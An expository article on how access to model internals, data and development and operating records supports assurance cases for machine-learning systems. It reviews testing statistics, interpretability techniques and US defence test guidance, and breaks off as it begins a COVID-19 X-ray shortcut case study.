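# Visibility into machine-learning models as evidence of trustworthiness

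## What visibility into a model means, and why tests alone leave a gap

Visibility into a machine-learning model means that people outside the team that built it have access to information about how it reaches its outputs. Buyers, regulators, test engineers and accident investigators ask for this information, usually because they must judge whether a system is fit for a particular use. It can come from the model's internals, its data, or records of its development or operation.

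Machine learning is a family of methods in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down, as a conventional program does. An outsider who has a conventional program's source code can, with patience, read what it does, but can't read a learned model in the same way because it is a very long list of numbers.

### How a model comes to be

In an invented example, a jam factory wants a camera that spots jars with a fragment of glass inside. The developers photograph many jars, label each picture "glass" or "clean", and set up a neural network, which is a chain of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The inputs x are pixel brightness values for the first units and the outputs of earlier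 units for later ones. A final unit turns the result into a score for "glass".

The weights and constants (together, the parameters) start as more or less random numbers. In training, the program runs a photograph through the network, measures how far the score is from the label, and calculates for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average error and η for the step size. After many steps the network scores most of the photographs correctly, and the developers freeze the parameters.

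A conventional rule such as "reject any jar under 340 grams" has a reason that somebody can look up, but nobody decided that a particular weight in a neural network should be 0.37. Training gave it that value because, together with the other weights, it lowered the error. Other values would have worked too. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights can do the same. Because networks with quite different parameters can behave identically, a parameter has no natural interpretation on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that a network often has millions or billions of weights, and say developers rely on the hope that a system which works on the training examples will work on all similar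 ones.

### Four kinds of access

A model's internals are its parameters and its activations, the values its units compute for a given input. Engineers call access to these white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where an examiner can only feed in inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access to the jar camera, an examiner could check which units respond to a glint of glass, switch some of them off and see what happens to the score, or try to prove something about the network's output for every input in a range.

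The data are the photographs and labels used for training and those the developers held back for testing. They matter more than data do in ordinary software because training data partly express the requirements, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Nobody writes down what glass in jam looks like, so the model has to learn it from the photographs, and it can also learn any unwanted pattern in them.

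Development records cover the model's specification, where the pictures came from and who labelled them, which versions the team trained, which tests each version passed or failed, and what changed afterwards. Dstl distinguishes between evidence from the finished product, which is mostly tests, and evidence about the process that produced it. Process evidence has to show both that the developers had good procedures and that they followed them.

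Operating records are logs of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps while the system runs. They are most useful after something has gone wrong. On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sequence of classifications from the car's sensors: vehicle at 5.6 seconds before impact, "other" at 5.2, vehicle at 4.2, then alternating between the two, bicycle at 2.6, unknown at 1.5, bicycle at 1.2. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never computed a path for her, although the sensors had detected something for several seconds. A record of the collision alone would not have shown whether the car had failed to detect her or had detected her and failed to use that information. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore argue that logging may deserve the same care as a safety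 function, and they cite the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, whose failures were very hard to prove.

### What the access should establish

The word "trustworthy" covers several things that need different evidence. David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, split it into three. A system is trustworthy, on the definition that Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, proposed, to the extent that three claims are true of it:

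1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well (the performance claim). A spam filter catches junk mail.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable (the avoidance claim). The filter does not also discard a letter from the hospital.
3. The people meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly (the employment claim). The filter's owner looks through the junk folder now and then, and does not assume that everything in it is rubbish.

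A filter that deleted every message would satisfy the first claim perfectly and fail the second. Engineers most easily forget the third, the employment claim. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. Such a car cannot be trustworthy however good its software is, because people are very bad at watching a machine that gives them nothing to do. Access to the internals therefore could never settle the employment claim by itself, and evidence for it has to come from people using the system. The US defence department's current guidance on testing AI-enabled systems uses the same three claims and connects them to visibility and explainability.

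Tate also distinguishes three words that tend to be confused in public discussion. "Trustworthy" describes the system itself, while "trusted" describes the attitude of the people around it, who may trust it too much or too little. A system is "assured" when the authorities who regulate its use have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit that use in specified contexts. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may well have made passengers trust the aircraft more, but it gave regulators no evidence that the aircraft was trustworthy. A system can also be trustworthy without being assured. Tate thinks machine learning is at the stage of early civil engineering, when engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than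 to know how much weight it could bear. A bridge could be sound without anyone having grounds to send a heavy load across it.

A National Academies committee endorsed this scheme in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) and recommended that the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) adopt it. It added that justified confidence differs by level. Testers set the conditions for releasing a system, while its users care less about tests in curated settings than about how it performs in the field and what happens when it degrades.

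### The skeleton of an assurance case

Safety and security engineers justify such confidence with an assurance case, an explicit, evidence-based argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy, with one significant claim at the top, narrower claims below that together establish it, and observations, measurements and experiments at the bottom. Tate adds that anyone making such an argument must also specify whom it has to convince and how sure that person needs to be. For the jar camera, the performance part might look like this.

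| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the line at normal speed and under the installed lights, the camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 jars that contain glass |
| Argument | Misses in the trial predict misses in production, because the trial jars came off the same line, held the kinds of fragment that breakages there produce, and were absent from the training data |
| Evidence | 3,000 jars with glass and no misses; a record of where each jar and fragment came from; a log showing that the tested version is the installed one |
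| Audience | The food-safety manager, who decides whether the line may run without a human inspector |
| Required confidence | 95% |

Only the first item of evidence is a test result. The other two come from data and development records, and without them the manager would not know where the sample of 3,000 jars came from or whether the camera had been trained on them. The avoidance claim needs its own branch, with evidence that the camera does not reject every jar with a large strawberry in it. The employment claim also needs its own branch, because even a perfect camera protects nobody if staff who are behind schedule put rejected jars back on the belt. A supermarket that buys the jam would be a different audience and might want a different case.

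Writers on assurance disagree somewhat over which claims belong at the top. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which incorporates the US defence department's ethical principles for AI, uses the single claim that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This combines Tate's first two claims and covers correct use by people only through the word "scope", so a reader can easily overlook it.

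In an earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby asked for arguments to use deductive steps, in which the higher claim must be true if the lower claims are, and to address counterclaims explicitly. They also warn against stopping at a claim about something measured ("the team inspected 3,000 jars") when the case needs one about something useful ("the camera rarely misses glass"). Dstl's rule of thumb is that assessors who have found no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough.

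### What a clean test record is worth

It would be simpler to test the camera for longer and skip the rest. How far that goes is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose the camera misses a fraction p of the jars that contain glass, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, that is, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

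p ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean trials the bound is 1 in 1,000, the figure in the table. A single miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the factory would need about 4,700 jars to support the same claim. A jam factory can test that many jars. But each tenfold tightening of the target takes ten times as many trials, and some systems have to meet targets that are many orders of magnitude tighter.

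US rules for commercial aircraft require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, so they conclude that the failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion hours. By the formula above, a tester would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Bloomfield and Rushby use a looser standard in their own calculation. Without other information, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n, so a billion hours of operation require roughly a billion hours of testing. That would take around 115,000 years on one machine, and more than a century with a thousand copies running day and night.

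Automated driving is no easier to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's death rate is no more than one per billion miles, about a tenth of the American rate for human drivers, would take 3 billion miles without a death. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, one respondent who works on driver-assistance systems had a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Supporting that target with the same confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of continuous driving by 10,000 vehicles. Strictly, the count would also restart with every update, since Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes.

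The second limit on testing, which applies even to the jam factory, is that the bound carries over to real use only if the trial was a fair sample of real use. Three thousand photographs of thirty jars are not 3,000 independent trials, and a trial with green bottle glass is weak evidence about clear glass. The National Academies committee said deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

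Worse, the trial and the training data can share the same defect. To put glass into the test jars, someone had to open and reclose them, which left the lids turned a few degrees too far. If the training jars were prepared the same way, the network may score jars by the angle of the lid. Engineers call this a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has nothing to do with the task. The camera would pass 3,000 trials, or 30,000, and still miss glass that fell in before the lids went on. More trials of that kind would only make everyone more confident. Someone who could look through the photographs, read the notes on how the jars were prepared, or trace which pixels drive the score would have some chance of noticing the problem.

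The avoidance claim has a related problem. The arithmetic assumes that inputs arrive roughly at random, but an adversary chooses them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite adversarial examples, in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice make a classifier change its answer, often drastically. Such inputs may be so rare among ordinary photographs that random testing hardly ever finds one, yet still be easy for an adversary to produce.

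### Why understanding has to make up the difference

Commercial aircraft meet their target without being tested for 100,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how the industry achieves this, and their explanation is the main argument for wanting more than black-box access to anything dangerous.

The engineers begin with hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm. They derive requirements from the hazards, a specification from the requirements, and the finished system from the specification. Then they check that the specification fulfils the requirements, that the implementation fulfils the specification, and that anything else in the system, such as an unused part of a software library, does no harm. If all of this goes well, they have good reason to believe that the system contains no dangerous faults. If they are 95% sure, testing only has to address the remaining 5% chance that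 a fault slipped through. By conservative Bayesian inference, n hours of testing without a failure then make another 10n likely, whereas without the prior confidence they would give only even odds of another n.

A second step reduces the testing further. Few copies of a new aircraft type fly in its first year, so the authorities may need confidence for only about 100,000 hours. With the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough, which takes a little over a year on one machine or six weeks on ten. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on through the life of the fleet.

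This scheme depends on the prior confidence, which comes from what Bloomfield and Rushby call near-complete understanding of what the critical parts do, how, why, and in what surroundings. They doubt that learned models can supply it. There is usually no specification to check the network against, because it was trained on examples instead. Nor can anyone go through the implementation and give a reason for each part, because the parts were produced by optimisation. In a footnote, they acknowledged research that links recognisable concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but judged in 2024 that it was still some way short of what assurance needs. A learned component may therefore not qualify for the tenfold gain, which would leave its assessors with the arithmetic alone.

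Their remedy is to avoid relying on the learned component. A conventionally engineered guard monitors it and overrides it when necessary, so only the guard needs full scrutiny. For example, an ordinary navigation system can keep an unmanned aircraft within a permitted block of airspace whatever the onboard network outputs. This works well when the guard's job is simple. But a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians has to locate them, which usually requires machine learning, so the guard raises the same problem as the component it monitors.

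The arithmetic in this argument is hard to dispute, and it applies to any system the assessor knows only by its test record. The judgement about learned models is less secure because it depends on the state of research, and better tools could overturn it, at least for small networks or narrow properties. Bloomfield and Rushby present their view as one end of a spectrum and welcome work at the other end, which tries to assure the learned component itself. They also concede that where failures are less grave, sound statistical testing could contribute adequate assurance, particularly when combined with carefully selected training data and checks while the system runs. Some evaluators go further and hold that good outcomes in real use are enough evidence, a view with serious support in breast screening. For the jar camera, the test record is probably enough to support the performance claim,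 provided someone has looked at the data and is satisfied that the jars were a fair sample.

### Visibility, transparency, interpretability, explainability

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to say what a given kind of access has achieved. Visibility, as above, means access. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the computation the model actually performs. A model can have a lot of one and very little of the other. A company that publishes a billion weights provides a great deal of visibility but very little interpretability, while a secret four-line scoring rule is easy to interpret for the few people who may see it.

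Explainability is the ability of a system, or of a tool applied to it, to give a particular audience understandable reasons for an output. It doesn't require anyone to understand the computation. For example, the explanation for a rejected loan might be that the lender's model would have approved it if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. The applicant can act on that without knowing anything about the model's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that such explanations can be manipulated, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how the model produced the output unless someone can check it independently.

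Transparency is the loosest of the four terms, and may refer to any of the others or to openness in general. In the list of properties that the National Academies' committee quotes, the US standards institute NIST pairs "transparent" with "accountable" and puts "explainable and interpretable" under a separate heading.

Even a person with full access and good tools may understand little. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries about assurance documents that look coherent but that no one involved really understands, a danger that grows as software drafts more of them. He cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something complicated until they are asked to explain it step by step. He proposes making decision makers state what they understand in a form that others can challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an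 Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, develop this proposal for decisions to deploy the most advanced AI systems. They propose testing whether the decision maker can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case for safety. They wrote such tests for a fictional robotics company, but no one has taken them, so it is not yet known whether they would identify a manager who had only skimmed the file.

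Tate is more sceptical of the vocabulary. He complains that writers who call for transparency assume the right kind will produce the right kind of trust, but never say how. The metaphor of a clear window also suggests that every observer would see the same thing, but an operator, a regulator and a member of the public need different facts, arranged differently. He also objects to the phrase "built-in trust" because trust, unlike the durability of a garment, depends on people other than the maker. Finding out what lets those people rely on a system to the right degree often takes trial and error with them. He wants developers to drop such terms and state which evidence supports which claim, for whom, and at what level of confidence.

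That gives Tate a test for explanations and all other outputs meant to make a system easier to follow. Tate writes that they are useful exactly when they improve appropriate reliance or raise stakeholders' confidence in an assurance claim. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A persuasive picture can raise confidence without justifying it, so the second condition should be read alongside Tate's definition of assurance, which requires justified confidence. Suppose the jar camera outlines in red the spot that led it to reject a jar. If the outline helps the operator find fragments faster and overrule false alarms more often, it is useful. It may be useless to the food-safety manager, who needs to know how many jars with glass get through, because the camera draws no outline on those jars.

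## The US defence test guidebook: techniques and contract terms

Military buyers have the same problem as the jam factory, but theirs is harder because contractors build the systems and an error can kill people. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is advice for the government teams who test such systems while the design can still change. In section 3.5, the department defines visibility much as above and stresses that people outside the development team should learn in which circumstances a model is trustworthy for its purpose. It wants these people to have enough visibility to judge performance, reliability and generalisation (how well the model does on data unlike the data it learned from) as far as the particular use demands, but it sets no fixed minimum. It also adopts Tate's three claims and treats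 visibility as a source of evidence for them.

### Why testers want the reasons behind an output

Testers can state the limits of an aircraft's good performance in a few numbers, such as ranges of altitude and speed. Inside those limits, its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as close to the speed of sound. This lets them test a limited set of conditions and interpolate between them. The Department of Defense warns that this method fails for many learned models. Unacceptable outputs can occur at scattered points throughout the range of inputs, and testers usually have no theory to predict where, so interpolation makes a model look more predictable than it is.

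Knowing which inputs drive a model should help developers estimate how it will perform with another sensor or in another country. They can also find the cause sooner when a fielded model drifts, meaning that its accuracy falls because conditions no longer match the training data. The Department of Defense gives risk management as another reason for visibility, because it thinks the biggest risk with many models is that nobody understands in which situations they are reliable.

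The central test in section 3.5 is whether a model makes its decisions "for the right reasons". Test cases cover few of the possible inputs, so a model may do well on them by coincidence. In the guidebook's chapter on contracts, the Department of Defense says that testers can extend a result to untested conditions only if they can assess whether the model's reasons were right.

"Coincidence" here covers both ordinary luck and shortcuts, such as the angle of the jam-jar lids. More trials remove only the luck, so the case for visibility depends mainly on shortcuts.

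The Department of Defense acknowledges that the test is hard to apply. It opens the section by stating that a human cannot know why many modern models give the answers they do, and it concedes that theory has not yet produced practical tools for mapping where a model performs well. The techniques it then lists therefore provide only partial evidence, and a tester has to know what each one can show.

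### Scoring the inputs: drop-column and Shapley values

Several of the techniques score a model's inputs by their influence on the output, an approach known as feature attribution. A feature is a single input variable. (The guidebook calls features "parameters", a word that usually means the model's weights.)

Suppose a simpler jam inspector receives two measurements per jar instead of a photograph. Feature A is the brightness of the brightest spot in the jam, and feature B is the angle of the lid. Half the jars contain glass, so a model with no features can only guess, with an accuracy of 0.50. A trained model reaches 0.70 with A alone, 0.60 with B alone, and 0.90 with both.

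In the drop-column method, the tester starts with the full model, deletes one feature from the data, retrains, and records how much the result changes. Without A, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, a loss of 0.30. Without B, it falls to 0.70, a loss of 0.20. The losses add up to 0.50, but the two features together raised accuracy by only 0.40. The method counts 0.10 of the gain twice, once for each feature, because that part appears only when both are present.

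Shapley values avoid the double count. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players, and here the features are the players. The tester adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, credits each feature with the gain when it is added, and averages its gains across all the orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
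| B first, then A | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The credits now add up to 0.40, the whole gain over guessing. For n features, the credit to feature k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out k, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the accuracy a set achieves. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. The Department of Defense mentions only an average over all models that lack the feature. With two features a plain average gives the same answer, but with three or more it generally doesn't, and the credits may no longer add up to the total.

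The tester learns that lid angle supplied 0.15 of the 0.40, which is a useful warning only to someone who already knows that lids have nothing to do with glass. The 0.25 for brightness could also mislead, since the bright spot could be a reflection of the factory's lamps. Both figures are averages over jars like those in the data, so they could be quite different on another production line, and they don't explain why the inspector rejected a particular jar. A tester can divide up a single jar's score in the same way, and the guidebook's entry allows for this because it refers to changes in the prediction.

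### Permutation, and the trouble with refitted models

In the standard permutation method, the tester takes the finished model, shuffles one feature's values among the test examples, and measures how far accuracy falls, without retraining. The Department of Defense guidebook instead describes training a new model on data in which random values have replaced the feature. A model trained that way learns to ignore the feature, so the procedure is close to the drop-column method.

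The Shapley entry has the same peculiarity. A version with retraining exists, but it requires a separate model for each of the 2ⁿ sets that n features can form, so twenty features would need more than a million trained models. The tools in common use leave the trained model unchanged and simulate the absence of a feature by filling in values from other examples.

Retraining can also mislead a tester about which features the installed model uses. Suppose brightness and lid angle each predict glass in a batch of jars with an accuracy of 0.90, and both together do no better. The installed model uses only lid angle. If the tester deletes lid angle and retrains, the new model switches to brightness and still scores 0.90, so lid angle seems not to matter. If the tester instead shuffles the lid angles and runs the installed model, its accuracy drops to 0.50. Retraining measures what information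 the data contain, so a tester who wants to know whether the installed model relies on the right features needs a method that doesn't change the model.

Shuffling a feature is less informative when that feature is correlated with others. If someone shuffles the lengths of military vehicles but leaves their weights in place, the model receives examples such as a three-metre vehicle that weighs forty tonnes. Its errors on such examples are weak evidence of how it uses length for real vehicles.

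### Saliency maps and LIME

Most of these techniques work poorly for images, because images have too many features and a single pixel means little. Testers can use a saliency map instead. They compute the partial derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software then highlights the pixels with the steepest slopes. With access to the weights, this takes about as long as one training step.

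A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so if the score is already as high as it can go, the slope may be nearly zero even for the pixels that made it high. A saliency map can also show the right location even when the model's reason is wrong. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical vehicle that brakes whenever its vision component detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. On a photograph of a real stop sign, this vehicle's map could look just like the map for a vehicle that recognises stop signs correctly, because the red paint and the octagon occupy the same pixels. Saliency maps can be unreliable about location too.

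LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the weights. It explains one output at a time, as follows.

1. The tester makes many variants of the input, for example by hiding different patches of a photograph or leaving out different words of a text.
2. The model scores every variant.
3. The tester fits a linear regression to the scores, score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if not. The usual procedure gives more weight to variants that resemble the original.
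4. The slopes b₁, b₂ and so on are the explanation. If the patch with the sign has a slope of 0.80 and the hedge behind it 0.01, the score depended on the sign.

The Department of Defense advises that LIME works best on models whose output is a continuous number, not a category. Most classifiers can still be used, because they compute a probability for each category before picking one, and the regression can use that probability. A more serious limit is that a straight line may fit the model badly even near the original input. The explanation is then wrong, which the tester can detect by checking the quality of the fit but not from the list of slopes alone. Like the saliency map, LIME also can't show that the vehicle that brakes at red is responding to the sign's colour rather than its shape, because hiding the sign hides both.

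### Metamorphic testing

Software testers normally compare an output with a specification of the correct output, called a test oracle. For a learned model there is often no oracle, because nobody has worked out the right answer for the new input. Metamorphic testing works without one, because the tester only needs to know how a particular change to the input should affect the output.

The Department of Defense distinguishes two versions of this test. In the first, the tester expects the output to change in a known way. If an image shifts ten pixels to the left, the box that a detector draws around a truck should shift by the same amount. In the second, the tester expects the output to stay the same, as when a photograph of the same truck gets slightly darker. If T is the alteration and f the model, f(T(x)) should equal f(x).

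Metamorphic testing can catch the vehicle that brakes at the colour red. The tester collects photographs of ordinary delivery vans, recolours them red and checks that the vehicle still doesn't brake. The department classes the method as a diagnostic that gives visibility, although it requires only black-box access. For this fault, it would be more informative than a map of the gradients. But somebody has to think of the right alteration, and a useless model can still give consistent results. A detector that never reports a stop sign would pass the van test, so the tester also needs an ordinary accuracy test.

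### Monitoring in the field, and the Cruise accidents

Developers often build diagnostic tools into a system and remove them before delivery. The Department of Defense suggests keeping them for the life of the system, even though they add weight and need power and cooling. Every retraining changes a model's performance, and nobody can generally predict by how much. The department compares these tools to the data port in a car, which lets a mechanic read the engine's history, and to the flight recorder in an airliner. A run-time monitor for a learned model would similarly record inputs, outputs and in some cases internal values, and store them on board or transmit them.

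A monitor can also intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby's guard does this, and the Department of Defense describes a variant called runtime assurance, in which the learned model runs beside a less capable but more dependable one. A decision module chooses between them from moment to moment. It might check whether the situation was rare in training, whether the input or output falls outside the training range, and whether a tiny change in the input would sharply change the output. With this design, the test team has the added work of showing that the module chooses correctly in real time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the backup can do the job. If the backup is a person, the team also has to assess that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

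The Department of Defense illustrates diagnosis after a failure with two accidents involving self-driving cars from the company Cruise. In the 2023 pedestrian accident, a car dragged a person while making what the department calls an unnecessary and inappropriate manoeuvre, and the injuries were life-threatening. In the other, a car hit an articulated bus in San Francisco. The analysis, by the engineer Missy Cummings, adapts the "Swiss cheese" model of human error: each layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Across the two cases she found failures in all four layers:

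- **Oversight:** the state had no mandatory standards for the design and operation of autonomous vehicles.
- **Design:** the cars relied on neural networks that could not forecast knock-on events, such as what follows when a pedestrian steps in front of a neighbouring vehicle.
- **Maintenance:** nobody had updated the road maps to show the correct number of lanes.
- **Testing:** the tests did not cover all the safety-critical features of the conditions in which the cars drove.

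Cruise essentially shut down its operations after the pedestrian's injury.

Anyone could establish that the standards were missing without opening the car's logs. An investigator would want to see what the software had detected and predicted from moment to moment to diagnose the failed forecast, and which version of the map the car had loaded to diagnose the map fault. The Department of Defense doesn't name the records behind these findings or mention any use of saliency maps, Shapley values or LIME. The example illustrates the variety of faults a diagnosis has to tell apart, but gives little detail about how monitoring finds them. The 2018 Uber crash makes a better case for logs because its sequence of changing labels was published.

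### Model cards and data cards

The techniques so far start from a finished model, whereas traceability, in the guidebook's sense, is the ability to reconstruct how the model came to behave as it does. The Department of Defense bases traceability on two documents that the developers write, a model card and a data card. The model card describes the model, its purpose, and its known shortcomings. The data card should give the source of the data, preferably with a contact, and the date and purpose of collection. It should also describe the examples and labels, every transformation (including any synthetic data), and the known limitations.

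For the jam inspector, a good data card would record how the glass got into the test jars, and a tester who read that might ask about the lids. But the developers write the card and can list only the shortcomings they know of. The Department of Defense is too optimistic when it suggests that a well-written model card should be enough to trace performance from the system's requirements to its output. It is more reasonable when it calls a detailed card a good sign about the contractor, and when it has test teams explore the data themselves for errors, gaps and unwanted bias.

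The next stage of testing, which examines systems under realistic conditions, adds a further safeguard. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), provides for an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never receive. The set must include examples unlike the training data. This protects the test result even if the data card is incomplete, provided that the independent examples don't share the hidden defect.

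### What the buyer has to put in the contract

A test team can use these techniques only if the supplier hands over what they require, and the requirements differ a good deal.

| Technique | What the test team needs |
|---|---|
| Drop-column; Shapley values with retraining | The training data and the means to train the model again |
| Permutation on the finished model | The model to run, and labelled test examples |
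| Saliency map | The weights, or software that computes slopes from them |
| LIME; metamorphic testing | The chance to run the model on inputs of their choice |
| Run-time monitoring | Logging built into the delivered system, and the right to read the logs |

Section 4.2 of the guidebook covers how to obtain such things. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) summed up its advice as "you get what you pay for" in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses.

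Department of Defense policy requires that training data be verified, validated and accredited for their intended use, and the contract determines how much of the data the government may inspect. This is simple when the government owns the data. When the contractor owns them, and especially when it has generated synthetic examples, it may regard them as valuable intellectual property and refuse to share them. The department expects testing to take longer in that case. It also notes that a sample typical of daily use is the wrong goal for many missions, because the system must work in very rare events. Developers are most likely to use synthetic data for those events, so the government may have the most trouble inspecting the examples that matter most.

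The buyer also has to order the diagnostic instruments, including those that record how the software reaches its decisions. Failures with different causes may look the same from outside. When a system falls short in a trial, the Department of Defense wants testers to be able to tell whether the cause was unrepresentative training data, a flawed decision algorithm, wrong information fed to a sound algorithm, poor integration with the rest of the system, or a bad plan for how people and machine should work together.

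Contractors can share information about the development process more easily than the data themselves, though they may be sensitive about it too. The Department of Defense wants to know how developers separated training examples from test examples, how they made synthetic data, and how performance changed from version to version. That history gives some indication of how much the next update might change the system's behaviour, and it can reduce the amount of testing needed.

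Testers should also look at the contractor's incentives. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and the detector will produce many more false alarms, possibly so many that nobody can use it. In Tate's terms, the contractor has earned the reward for the performance claim at the expense of the avoidance claim. Testers can find the cause by reading the contract, without a saliency map.

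Where people and machines work closely together, the Department of Defense recommends instruments that measure the operator as well as the machine, and in particular how the two perform together when the operator is overloaded or under stress. The contract may also need to require the government to supply typical users for the trials, because the contractor's own engineers would not represent them well.

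All of this costs money, and the guidebook gives no prices or standard clauses. It suggests that the buyer invite bids with different levels of disclosure, so that the test team can estimate how much time and testing each level would save. The Department of Defense recommends that testers raise disclosure in the first requests for information, well before a formal programme exists. That seems sound, since a supplier has much less reason to give up training data after winning the contract.

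### How far the guidance reaches

Most of the techniques in section 3.5 serve the performance claim by helping a tester judge whether good results will carry over to new conditions. They contribute less to the avoidance claim. Attribution can reveal a suspicious dependence, but it does not search for the worst thing a model might do. The Department of Defense leaves that search to adversarial testing and to formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Runtime assurance limits the damage when the other methods miss something.

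Section 3.5 offers very little on the employment claim. The Department of Defense says visibility tools can help users trust a system to the right degree, but it cites no experiment in which they did. The useful advice is elsewhere in the guidebook, in the contract terms for measuring operators and in a chapter that recommends testers study how people will employ the system while its design can still change.

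The section also reports no trial of how often any of these techniques finds a real or planted fault. A test team that follows it will know what to try, but not how much confidence a clean saliency map or set of Shapley values should add to an assurance case. The department's advisers have not even settled what trustworthiness means. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides from the nonprofit MITRE for the same test office, defines it in terms of keeping information confidential, intact and available. The slides propose measuring trustworthiness with checklist questions about the development process, such as whether the requirements specify activity logs. The answers shape the test plan. For example, if nobody has defined the hardware's limits, the testers run it until it fails. That is a sensible way to plan tests,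 but a fully ticked checklist shows that good plans existed, which is weaker evidence than a record of how the system behaved.

The guidebook has about a page on generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The Department of Defense calls testing it a discipline still in its infancy. People use these models for tasks that nobody trained them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the main one. The attribution techniques are hard to apply because a prompt can be any length, which leaves no fixed column to drop, and because testers must turn a free-form answer into a number before they can compute a slope or a Shapley value. The manual on operational testing excludes both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until suitable procedures mature. In June 2025 Jordan and Sparrow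 announced plans for a second edition of the guidebook with new material on both, and on risk management and formal methods.

The September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems extends the idea of built-in diagnostics under the name "cognitive instrumentation". The Department of Defense uses this term for tools inside the system that record what it perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it arrived at a plan. With these records, a tester could distinguish a coding error from a bad algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor. The department expects high engineering costs and more data than a test team can easily handle. It also acknowledges that records from learned components may not make the system understandable, so testers may still need explanation tools such as those in the earlier guidebook. The guidebook states that tools and resources for cognitive instrumentation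 are currently lacking, and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explanation methods.

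## A COVID-19 X-ray classifier that relied on the wrong features

The US guidebook cites no trial in which saliency maps or similar tools uncovered a real fault, but there is one in medical imaging. In 2020 many research teams trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and some reported near-perfect scores. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated whether such networks recognised the disease or used a shortcut, like the jam camera that scores jars by the angle of the lid. They published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. In Tate's terms, the case is about the performance claim, here whether the network would do its job in a hospital that had not supplied its training images.

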